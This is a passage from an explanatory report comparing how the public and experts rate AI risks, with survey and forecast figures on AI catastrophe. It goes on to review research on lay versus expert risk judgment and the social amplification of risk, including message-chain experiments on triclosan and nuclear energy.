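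The public's average ratings varied less from statement to statement than the experts' did. For likelihood, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 29 points for the public and 38 for the experts. For risk, it was 19 and 31. Part of this difference could be chance, because only about 25 experts rated each statement, compared with about 230 members of the public, and averages from smaller groups vary more by chance. Allowing for this would reduce the experts' spread for risk from 31 points to about 29, which is still much larger than the public's.

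Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts make finer distinctions than the public between possible developments. That fits the study of the EU's AI Act, in which ordinary people saw only small differences between the 48 AI systems. People whose ratings are closer together can still rank the developments correctly, but knowing which development they are rating tells you less about how worried they will be.

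The groups disagreed strongly about some statements, including these ten.

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | 42.3 | 30.7 |
| leads to personal loneliness | 25.9 | −21.6 | 39.8 | 17.6 |
| escapes human control | 18.1 | −24.2 | 57.2 | 43.9 |
| favours certain groups of people | 13.0 | 66.7 | 38.2 | 62.3 |
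| improves our health | 19.7 | 69.3 | 5.2 | −18.7 |
| is humorous | −18.0 | 44.4 | −22.5 | −59.6 |
| helps us have better relationships | −46.3 | 0.0 | 32.5 | −31.4 |
| explains its decisions | −0.1 | 30.2 | 11.3 | −50.8 |
| drives cars by itself | 68.9 | 60.2 | 36.1 | −11.1 |
| administers justice | −28.7 | −6.2 | 64.6 | 39.5 |

The public thought it more likely than not that AI would escape human control, while the experts thought it less likely than not. AI favouring certain groups was the clearest case of a danger that the experts saw and the public largely missed. The experts ranked it seventh of 71 for risk, and the public ranked it about 35th. People who study AI have probably come across many examples of biased systems, while someone who loses a job or a loan because of one may never find out.

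The public and the experts both thought self-driving cars were likely, but only the public thought they were risky. The two groups can therefore disagree about risk even when they agree about what will happen. The public also ranked AI administering justice fourth for risk, while the experts ranked it 21st. The public's ranking fits the widespread fear of AI judges in the 20-country survey.

### The weight of risk

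Two people can see the same risks and benefits in a technology and still disagree about whether it is a good thing, because one of them cares more about the risks. To test for this, Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings and used regression to predict how positively they saw AI overall. With the ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the results were:

public: value ≈ −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

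experts: value ≈ −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

Both groups gave more weight to benefit than to risk when valuing AI, but the public gave risk more weight than the experts did. If two members of the public see equal benefit in AI but one sees 50 points more risk on the original scale, the formula predicts that this person will value AI about 18 points less. For two experts with the same difference, it predicts a gap of about 10 points.

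Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce, but their appendix makes this conclusion doubtful. There they compare statements instead of people, asking whether the developments that a group finds riskier are also the ones it values less. In this comparison, the weight of risk is practically the same for the public (−0.50) and the experts (−0.48), so experts seem to dislike risky uses of AI about as much as everyone else does.

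The difference between the public and experts may come from the affect heuristic, in which people judge risks and benefits by their overall feeling about something. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI usually saw less benefit (a correlation of −0.64). This link was weaker among experts (−0.30), who were more likely to see AI as both useful and dangerous. Together, perceived risk and benefit predicted 82% of the variation in how much value the public saw in AI, and 55% among experts.

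### Forecasts of disaster

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks for probabilities, which the German study did not. It regularly surveys experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that one early round included 1,022 members of the public, 58 superforecasters and 277 experts. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people working in industry and researchers at policy think tanks.

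The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the public's median forecast as a 35% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. These forecasts come from the panel's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

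The panel also considered a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive. If AI remains only a capable assistant until 2030, the median expert puts the chance of this at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the figures are 5% and 10%.

Which figures to use depends on how fast AI improves. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of warnings from the heads of AI companies that superintelligence is imminent. If those warnings are right, the higher figures apply.

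The public thinks the worst outcomes are more likely than experts do. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that the median American respondent put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, so opinions varied widely. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier tournament in which forecasters estimated the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

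| Event caused by AI | Experts or forecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% (LEAP experts) | 35% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | about 3% (forecasting tournament) | about 15% |

The public thinks the smaller disaster is less likely than specialists do, but thinks extinction is more likely. Specialists consider the smaller disaster about 20 times as likely as extinction, while the public's figures for the two differ by a factor of just over two. The figures come from different surveys with different end dates, so the exact ratios aren't reliable, but the difference between them is too large to ignore.

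Lichtenstein and colleagues found much the same pattern in a 1978 study, in which people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. People who have no idea how likely an event is often choose a moderate number, which raises estimates of extinction and lowers estimates of smaller accidents. This may also help explain why the German public's ratings were closer together than the experts'.

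AI doesn't seem to be people's main worry, even when they give a high estimate of the chance that it will cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities reports that the public is substantially less concerned about AI risk than about nuclear weapons or climate change. Perhaps many people who put the chance of extinction from AI at 15% don't feel as if they have a 15% chance of being killed.

### Why the comparisons disagree

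The public looks more worried than experts in the German study and less worried in LEAP's forecasts of a harmful event. The two studies used different experts, but LEAP found the same conflict within its own panel. In April and May 2026, it asked what overall effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers, which appear here with the harmful-event forecasts from the following wave.

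| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public was the least positive about AI and the least likely to expect a major harm event, while the superforecasters were the most positive and the most likely to expect one. These results are compatible because people can view a technology positively and still expect it to cause major harm. For example, most people would bet that another airliner will crash before 2050, and most would still say that aviation does more good than harm.

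The chance of a disaster also depends on how powerful and widespread AI becomes, and the public expects slower progress than experts do. Experts thought AI would probably be able to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but the public's median forecast was 2037. On average, experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 now expect AI to reach 8.06 by 2040 on a scale of a technology's importance to society, while the public expects 7.25. An 8 on this scale is comparable to electricity and a 10 to the rise of humans. The Germans in the other study also considered most developments less likely than the experts did. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped can strongly dislike it and still doubt that it will ever cause $100 billion in damage.

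By contrast, the German public's ratings of risk were only weakly correlated with its ratings of likelihood (0.15 across the 71 statements). Members of the public also rated AI destroying humanity as less risky to themselves (42.3) than AI running companies (48.6). Their answers probably reflect a mixture of how bad each outcome would be and the chance of harm, with a good deal of feeling added. The end of humanity should have ranked first if they were rating only severity, and the correlation with likelihood should have been stronger if they were rating the chance of harm.

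The studies also differ in who would suffer the harm. The German question was about risk to oneself, while LEAP covers deaths and damage anywhere in the world. An AI professor can reasonably expect AI to kill people and still consider their own risk low. The experts in Germany thought AI was unlikely to threaten their own careers and rated this as a low risk (−13.3), while the public rated it as somewhat risky (15.1).

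The public may be right to see more personal risk than experts do. Experts in the Delphi study judged AI users and the public to be highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks, but AI developers to be only moderately to highly vulnerable. If they are right, some of the 15-point gap in the German study may reflect a real difference in who will be harmed.

Brauner and colleagues also asked about harm to society, but left the answers out of their analysis because they correlated very strongly with ratings of personal risk. This correlation suggests that ratings of risk to society would have put the 71 statements in a similar order, though they could still have been higher or lower overall. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's survey, for example, people were noticeably more likely to see AI as very risky for society than for the average American.

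The choice of experts can't explain the conflict within LEAP, but it affects how worried experts appear to be. LEAP's experts thought that if a major harm event happened by 2050, there was a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying this by 62% gives a chance of roughly 16% for an event that might kill only 50 people. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance, 21.5%, that dangerous capabilities alone would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even though that would require over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm to society.

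Some of that gap comes from the methods. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull upwards, while LEAP reports medians. The Delphi definition of catastrophe also includes losses of democracy and privacy, which LEAP's does not. The panels also include different kinds of experts. Delphi participants needed either at least two years in a relevant role, such as AI governance or safety, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. People who choose that career probably take the danger more seriously than economists or the academics in the German study do. A headline that the public is "more worried than experts" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which experts were surveyed.

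### Matches and gaps

The table below compares the Delphi experts' judgments with the closest available evidence about the public. Most of that evidence is from the German study, where a rank of 1 marks the development the public saw as the riskiest of the 71. A match means that both groups treat the harm as prominent, though they may disagree about how probable it is.

The comparison is rough because the Delphi scale measures how much damage a risk could do, while participants in the German study rated danger to themselves. Loss of privacy can worry millions of people without coming close to the Delphi definition of catastrophe, which for privacy means a total surveillance state. The academics in the German study ranked AI knowing everything about them second of 71, so the public isn't alone in worrying about privacy. The comparison on environmental harm is also rough, because participants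 rated the 48 systems one at a time, and a single exam-grading program uses little electricity, while the Delphi experts considered the data centres behind all of AI.

The public's fear of AI judges and politicians is harder to explain away. These uses fall under what the Delphi study calls loss of human agency, which was not among the experts' top five risks for either severity or concern. Conversely, two risks at the top of the experts' list have no counterpart in the public surveys, so it is unknown whether the public underestimates the dangers of an AI race.

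| Delphi risk | Experts' judgment | Evidence on the public | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | top five for severity; 21.5% chance of catastrophe | none on the risk as a whole | no comparable question |
| Competitive dynamics | top five; 16.6% | none | no comparable question |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | top five; 21.0%; most common top concern | criminal misuse ranks 1st of 71 and AI determining warfare 3rd | match |
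| Power centralisation | top five; 18.0% | influence by an elite ranks 24th of 71 | gap: experts give it more prominence |
| False information | top five; 12.8% | 72% of Americans belong to groups that are typically "very" or "extremely" concerned about inaccurate information, and about five other harms | match |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | AI escaping human control ranks 8th of 71 | match |
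| Inequality and unemployment | 11% even with precautions | AI destroying many jobs ranks 18th of 71 | match |
| Environmental harm | 12% even with precautions | lowest of 13 risks in the 48-system study | gap: experts give it more prominence |
| Loss of privacy | outside the top five | highest of 13 risks in the 48-system study; AI supervising private life ranks 2nd of 71 | gap: the public gives it more prominence |
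| Loss of human agency | outside the top five | AI administering justice ranks 4th of 71 and AI making political decisions 5th | gap: the public gives it more prominence |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 20th of 24 for severity; 8th as a top concern | 66.7% expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, as do 68.4% of LEAP's experts | match with LEAP's experts; gap with the Delphi severity ranking |

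## When the public and experts disagree, is the public wrong?

Psychologists and lawyers have debated for decades whether experts' greater knowledge means the public is wrong when the two disagree. Most of this debate has been about nuclear power and toxic chemicals.

### First or twentieth

In *Rating the Risks*, students and League of Women Voters members both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. A third lay group, from a service organisation called the Active Club, ranked it eighth, so lay people also disagreed with one another.

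The experts' ratings followed the best available figures for annual deaths very closely, and the psychologists concluded that experts took "risk" to mean deaths per year. The experts' ratings were unrelated to dread, control or any of the other seven characteristics on the questionnaire. Lay ratings followed deaths only moderately, and dread and lethality helped to predict those ratings. To some extent the two groups were answering different questions, so both could be right.

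But the public and experts also disagreed about facts. The psychologists asked lay people how much deadlier a disastrous year would be than an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and more than 25% gave answers that implied at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment from 1975, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers. It put the odds against such an accident in the following year at about 2,000,000 to 1.

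An accident that would kill 3,300 people and has a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of happening each year adds less than 0.002 expected deaths a year. That is small enough for an expert who thinks in annual averages to almost ignore, but not for someone who pictures the disastrous year. *Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death figures to this potential for disaster.

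### The case for expert estimates

Stephen Breyer, who later became a US Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public fear makes regulation wasteful. According to Zubler's (1994) review, Breyer argues that people overestimate some small risks, and Congress responds with strict but inconsistent laws. When these laws fail to protect people, the public becomes more cynical and fearful and demands even stricter ones.

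Breyer's best evidence is the cost of the rules. One rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion, or 42,000 times as much. Even if only a few more lives could be saved at the lower price, spending the money there would do more good. Regulation can also cause deaths. Breyer describes sewage rules that were intended to save one life every five years but would have caused two extra cancer deaths a year, or ten for each life saved, because they encouraged the burning of waste.

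Public fear can also leave serious hazards neglected. In a 1990 comparison by the US Environmental Protection Agency's scientific advisers, the public gave high priority to industrial pollution of waterways and little to radon, an invisible radioactive gas, while experts did the reverse.

Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, insulated from politics, to set priorities across government. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar proposal in *Laws of Fear* (2005). According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), written by one of Sunstein's critics, Sunstein blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking and expected insulated experts to reason more deliberately.

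There is good evidence that the public has a distorted view of danger. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers, which ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although diseases killed almost 100 times as many people. Laypeople's estimates of deaths from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the papers reported. With the true death rates held constant, the correlations rose to 0.89 and 0.85. Newspapers may mislead their readers, or editors may print what readers already care about, but either way the estimates are a poor guide to what people die from.

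Senator Joseph Biden called Breyer "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer's answer to this kind of objection was that Congress and the public could oversee a single body with published criteria more easily than hundreds of scattered decisions. Zubler accepted the economics but worried about how far such a body would reach. Workers, for instance, judge the dangers of their own jobs fairly accurately, and two patients may reasonably disagree about whether a drug is worth its side effects. Another review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle* objected that some of Breyer's "problems" were policies that reflected other values, and that the public might be right when a risk is truly uncertain.

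### What people weigh besides deaths

Slovic and his colleagues had already made a case for taking lay judgments seriously. They argued that people often resist expert reassurance because they are sensitive to possible catastrophes, know that experts disagree, and remember past mistakes. Doctors once irradiated children's enlarged tonsils, for example, and officials let people watch atomic bomb tests at close range.

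Slovic and colleagues also list considerations that summary statistics leave out, including whether people chose the risk, whether it threatens future generations, and whether those who bear it also get the benefits. Suppose two factories each cause one death a year. One kills a well-paid volunteer who knew the danger, and the other kills a neighbour who never agreed to it and gains nothing from the factory. The factories count equally in a table of annual deaths, but few people would judge them equally. Experts have no special authority on how much that difference should matter.

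This is a strong argument about values, but it can't justify a mistaken belief about facts. Someone may reasonably think that 10,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 10,000 separate deaths, but that doesn't make such an accident more likely. Anyone who defends the public's judgment therefore has to say which part of a fear is a preference and which part is a prediction. The psychometric ratings can't separate the two, because respondents give a single number for risk.

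Slovic and colleagues also argue for involving the public on practical grounds, because managing hazards depends on ordinary people obeying safety rules and voting for sensible laws. Even if experts were much better judges of risk, giving them sole control would improve efficiency in the short term but give up the long-term work of building an informed public.

### Values and group loyalties

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argue in *Fear of Democracy* that people form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their cultural worldviews, meaning their ideas of what a good society looks like. They call this cultural cognition. For example, someone who distrusts big business may be quicker than someone who admires enterprise to believe that a chemical plant is dangerous. They reject the view that the public is frightened while experts are clear-headed.

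If Kahan and colleagues are right, fears that look irrational express values. Sunstein's remedy, a cost-benefit analysis that discards those fears, would then detach the law from the kind of society people want, as well as correct errors. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, add that worldviews also pervade expert assessments, and that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular ones.

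Unlike ignorance alone, the theory explains why well-informed people on opposite sides draw opposite lessons from the same event. Some people thought the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant proved that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others thought it proved that the safety systems worked.

The idea that people's fears express their worldviews also creates a difficulty for its defenders. If a fear of chemicals is really a judgement about capitalism, regulating the chemicals is an odd way to respond to it. Kahan and colleagues concede that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that it keeps the law out of a divisive contest between worldviews. Worldviews also may not explain much, since Sjöberg found that cultural theory, an older version of this idea, explained only 5% of the variation in perceived risk. Most hazards, such as artificial sweeteners, never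 become associated with political loyalty.

### How reliable are the experts?

All these arguments depend partly on how well experts judge risk, and their record is mixed. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which car mechanics with about 15 years of experience estimated why cars fail to start. Some saw a diagram of possible causes that left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and they largely overlooked the missing causes. Judging by the answers of mechanics who saw the full diagram, they should have assigned about 44% of failures to "all other problems", but they assigned only 21.5%. Ordinary people made a similar mistake.

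In another test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the actual height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of all seven missing would have been 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128.

Overlooked causes of failure are especially dangerous when safety depends on backups. If five systems each fail independently once in 100 emergencies, all five should fail together once in 10 billion emergencies. But at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the safety systems' cables ran too close together, and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

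Experts' judgments can also vary with who employs them. In *Intuitive toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) found that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict harm to humans. A Canadian follow-up, *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995), linked toxicologists' technical judgments to their gender and worldviews as well as their affiliation. This is some support for cultural cognition among experts. But the same study found the public insensitive to dose, a plain error about how poisons work, so it does little to show that experts and the public are equally reliable.

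Rowe and Wright's *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* reviewed the nine existing studies and found little evidence for the well-known belief that experts judge risk differently from lay people, or that they judge it more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in later ones the experts differed from the public in social and demographic traits that also affect risk judgments. For example, if most of the experts are men, and men tend to worry less, an apparent effect of expertise may be due to gender.

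*An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments of risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) reports that only one earlier study had checked both expert and lay estimates of risk against the true figures. In that study, 15 experts from a mixture of fields came closer to actual death rates than the lay samples. Wright and colleagues then tested insurance underwriters and university students, and both groups ranked lethal events quite well. This leaves expert superiority unproven rather than refuted. Underwriters price risks for a living, but they aren't specialists in every cause of death, and nine studies are too few to settle much.

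### Which AI risks fit which argument?

Agreement with experts is a good test of lay judgment when the experts have solid evidence. For cars, they had death counts. For nuclear power, they had no record of catastrophic accidents, but they had working reactors and could analyse how known parts might fail. For the gravest AI harms, there is no casualty record, the systems that might cause them may not exist yet, and experts' own estimates differ widely.

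Breyer's argument is strongest for AI harms that someone can count soon, such as crashes by self-driving cars, money lost to AI-assisted fraud, or wrong answers from a medical chatbot. The German public rated self-driving cars as risky, while academic experts did not. Comparing the cars' crash rates per kilometre with those of human drivers on similar roads can show which group is closer to the truth. The argument also applies to dangers that people overlook. As with radon, a victim of biased AI decisions may never notice them, but an auditor can submit matched applications and count the rejections. If auditors keep finding bias, the public should worry more than it does.

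Slovic's argument is strongest where a government or employer imposes AI on people who can't refuse it. A sentencing program could make fewer errors than human judges and still be objectionable, because defendants can't question its reasoning or didn't consent to its use. Error rates matter, and experts can measure them, but experts can't decide for the public how many more errors to accept in order to keep the right to a human judge.

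Cultural cognition currently explains little of the public's general worry about AI, because politics barely predicts how worried Americans are. It may explain more where AI enters an existing political fight, such as those over policing, immigration or election advertising, though this is a guess based on older hazards. The theory is probably more useful as a warning about the experts, whose backgrounds could bias their estimates in either direction. Some AI specialists work for companies that sell the technology, and others chose their careers because they feared it.

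None of the three arguments settles who is right about catastrophe. Lay people's lack of knowledge doesn't make the specialists' figures reliable, and the specialists' overconfidence is no evidence for the public's figures. The physicist John Holdren raised a related problem in 1976, in a passage that Slovic and colleagues quote. Nuclear systems are so complex, Holdren argued, that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis swamps the tiny chance of an accident that the analysis produces. Suppose an analysis gives a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000,000, but there is a 1% chance that it is badly wrong and the real figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then

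0.99 × 0.0000005 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000105

or about 1 in 95,000, which is 21 times the original estimate. Doubting the experts was therefore a reason to worry more about reactors.

With AI, the same doubt can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, because many specialists' estimates are already large. If a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, but there is an even chance that its reasoning is worthless and the real figure is 1%, the overall chance falls to 5.5%. If the real figure would instead be 30%, the overall chance rises to 20%. Holdren's argument gave critics of nuclear power a reason to think the official figure was too low, but it doesn't show whether the public fears an AI catastrophe too much or too little.

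## Why do some accidents alarm the public while others pass unnoticed?

An accident can change how worried the public is within days, and the size of the change may have little to do with the damage. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted down. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wrote that the escaped radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but that few accidents in American history had cost society as much. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant, increased opposition to nuclear power, and led to stricter regulation and reduced operation of reactors around the world.

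Conventional risk analysis misses most of this harm because it counts only the expected direct harm, such as deaths per year. To explain why people sometimes react strongly to risks that experts consider minor, Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework. In this framework, the media, institutions and groups strengthen or weaken signals about a hazard, and so change its social effects.

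### From an event to its ripple effects

The framework borrows its main idea from communications theory, in which a message travels from a source through one or more transmitters to a receiver. Each transmitter strengthens some parts of the message, weakens or drops others, adds something new and passes it on. The transmitters, which Kasperson and colleagues call "amplification stations", include scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners, circles of friends and anyone else who hears about a risk and tells somebody.

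The process starts with an event, such as an accident or the discovery of pollution. People and organisations select and interpret some of the information about it. Suppose a factory releases a certain amount of a pollutant every day. A scientist might conclude that this amount endangers health, a regulator might add that it exceeds the legal limit, and a campaigner might present it as typical of big business. Kasperson and colleagues think that symbols such as "big business" may change a message more than anything else.

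Even experts select which risks to emphasize. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency acted on ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was already anxious about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. Journalists and politicians therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water, but not about those from the air.

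People and organisations then pass the information on, and four features can make it more alarming: the amount of coverage, open disagreement about the facts, drama and symbolic associations. During the Three Mile Island accident, for example, there was a report that a hydrogen bubble could explode within two days and blow the top off the reactor. Heavy coverage may raise fear even when it is balanced, because it reminds people of earlier accidents and because reassuring statements may not cancel out frightening ones.

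How people respond to an accident depends partly on mental shortcuts, the views of the groups they belong to, and what they think the accident implies about the future. They may shun a place or product, protest, or demand new laws. Kasperson and colleagues note that these reactions often depend less on deaths and injuries than on whether the people in charge seem competent and fair, and whether there is someone to blame.

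An accident's ripple effects are its consequences beyond the harm to its direct victims. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a prestigious cheese, because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated until they discovered that worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, had fallen by more than 25%. Ripple effects can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators worldwide shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though these are by far the riskiest stages of operation.

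### Signal value

The framework explains strong reactions to small accidents mainly by their signal value, the degree to which people take an event as a warning that worse accidents of the same kind may follow. In an example from Kasperson and colleagues, a train wreck may kill many people but cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains and know that they sometimes crash. A minor accident at a nuclear reactor may kill nobody and still alarm the country, because people conclude that the operators don't understand or can't control the technology.

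Such a reaction can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 90% chance that a new type of plant is a good design, with one accident every 10,000 years, and a 10% chance that it is a bad design, with one every 100 years. Her estimate of the chance of an accident in any year is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

or about 1 in 900. If the plant has an accident in its first year, the probability that the design is bad rises to

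(0.1 × 0.01) / 0.00109 ≈ 0.92

and her estimate of the yearly chance rises to about 1 in 109. That is more than eight times as high, even if the accident hurt nobody. One more train crash would hardly change her opinion of trains, because millions of earlier journeys have already shown how often they crash.

The calculation justifies more worry about plants of the same design, but not about unrelated technologies. Kasperson and colleagues suspected, however, that Three Mile Island had also increased concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

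An event can have high signal value without any accident, as these examples from the 1988 article show.

| Event | What people may conclude |
|---|---|
| Scientists report that certain chemicals are destroying the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared |
| Regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience | The people in charge are hiding the risks |
| News reports describe chemicals spreading beyond a waste site | The people in charge have lost control |
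| Scientists disagree about a study of a hazard's effects on health | The experts don't understand the hazard |
| Regulators announce that a pollutant in drinking water is a very low risk compared with others | The people in charge don't care who gets hurt |

In the last row the regulators are trying to calm people down, and what they say may even be true.

### Attenuation

Attenuation, the opposite of amplification, occurs when a serious hazard draws little public concern. Kasperson and colleagues cite radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are highly carcinogenic mould toxins that can occur in peanut butter. Aflatoxins have almost none of the features that amplify a risk. Nobody can see them, any cancer would appear years later, and no doctor could trace it to a particular jar. A journalist would have no event to report and no obvious victim to interview.

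People have to play down some risks, since nobody could get through the day while paying full attention to every one. But they and their governments may then do too little about the serious ones.

Danger can go unnoticed because false reassurance spreads, as well as because people stay silent. In the network experiments described in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, participants could signal to their neighbours that they were safe or in danger. When a disaster was coming, false reassurance spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds, after participants had gained some experience. This was a game with an artificial disaster, but it shows that bad news doesn't always travel faster.

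### What people lose and exaggerate

Laboratory studies have tested how people change a message as they pass it on. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) set up 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. That person then discussed triclosan with a second, who discussed it with a third, and so on down the chain.

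Most of the information was lost as it passed from person to person. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next position and three reached the end, all of them distorted. People further along introduced seven new pieces, two of which survived. The messages in different chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first message was missing from another's, and by the tenth position this was 87%. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

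Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. If *p* is a person's position in the chain, the share of the original statements remaining was roughly

positive statements: *p*^−0.96

negative statements: *p*^−0.62

At the tenth position, these formulas give 11% for positive statements and 24% for negative ones. A message that began with ten of each would end with about one positive statement and two or three negative ones, so its negative share would rise from 50% to 69%. The researchers call this amplification, but it happened mostly because people forgot or left out positive statements. On average, people made fewer negative statements than they had heard, but the messages became more one-sided.

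The messages also influenced listeners. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this influence with a simple rule, in which worry runs from 0 to 1:

new worry = old worry + 0.45 × (negative share of the message − old worry)

Under the rule, someone with a worry of 0.4 who hears a message that is 80% negative should move to 0.58. But the line the researchers fitted to their data also subtracts a constant of 0.14, which the rule leaves out. With it, the same person moves only to 0.44. Participants knew nothing about triclosan beforehand, so the first questionnaire asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally, and the second asked about triclosan. This change of subject may account for some of the apparent change in worry, and may explain the constant.

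Results varied so much within and between chains that Moussaïd and colleagues used computer simulations to study the longer-term effects. After 50 steps, messages had usually become either very alarming or very reassuring. A neutral message became alarming in groups that started out worried and reassuring in groups that started out relaxed. If the simulations are right, conversation among like-minded people can make a risk seem smaller as easily as it can make it seem larger.

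### What dread adds

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, ran a similar experiment with 154 people who wrote messages to one another in chains. Seven chains dealt with nuclear energy, which people dread, and seven with food additives, which they dread less. The first person in each chain read articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements.

| | Nuclear energy | Food additives |
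|---|---|---|
| Average concern, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Negative share of statements, whole chain | 74% | 65% |
| Rate at which statements vanished | 37% | 35% |
| Rate at which people distorted statements | 43% | 46% |
| Rate at which new statements appeared | 45% | 37% |

Dread had no reliable effect on how much information people lost, distorted or invented, but it made messages more negative overall, by nine percentage points. Messages about nuclear energy became reliably more negative along the chain, while those about food additives did not. Jagiello and Hills conclude that dreaded topics become negative faster. However, their test comparing the two trends found no reliable difference, so the evidence that dread speeds up amplification is weaker than the evidence that it makes messages more negative overall.

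Dread also made no reliable difference to how much people changed their minds. Perceived risk rose by an average of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by about the same amount for both topics. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dread, because the two topics differ in many other ways and participants had probably discussed both before. The questions differed too, since one asked about a new nuclear plant nearby and the other about additives in the whole country's food.

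The experiment also tested a remedy. Each chain split in two at the sixth position, and in one branch the sixth person read the original balanced articles as well as the latest message. This person distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for the sixth person in the other branch, but messages about nuclear energy remained more negative than at the start. With only seven chains on each topic, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Prior knowledge seemed to help more. People who said they knew more about a topic wrote less negative messages and changed their minds less.

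A later study, *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020), suggests that the slant may not appear at every step. People read articles about triclosan and then wrote a message to inform someone else. Half had just taken a stressful test of public speaking and mental arithmetic. When only positive and negative statements are counted, as in the earlier triclosan experiment, the unstressed group slightly softened the news, with a negative share of about 77% in their messages compared with 81% in the articles. As a share of all statements, negative ones rose from 36% in the articles to 43% in the messages, because people left out many of the neutral statements.

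The stressed group's messages were less negative, and its members' concern rose by 11 points out of 100 after they read the articles, compared with 23 in the unstressed group. However, people who reported *feeling* more stressed were more concerned and wrote more alarming messages. So it is too simple to assume that an alarming event causes stress, which then makes people spread more alarm.

Participants in these experiments heard from one person or read a fixed set of articles, and could not look anything up. After a real accident, people hear from many sources and can go back to the original report. That should slow the loss of facts, but it might do less to reduce the slant.

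### Real hazards in the news

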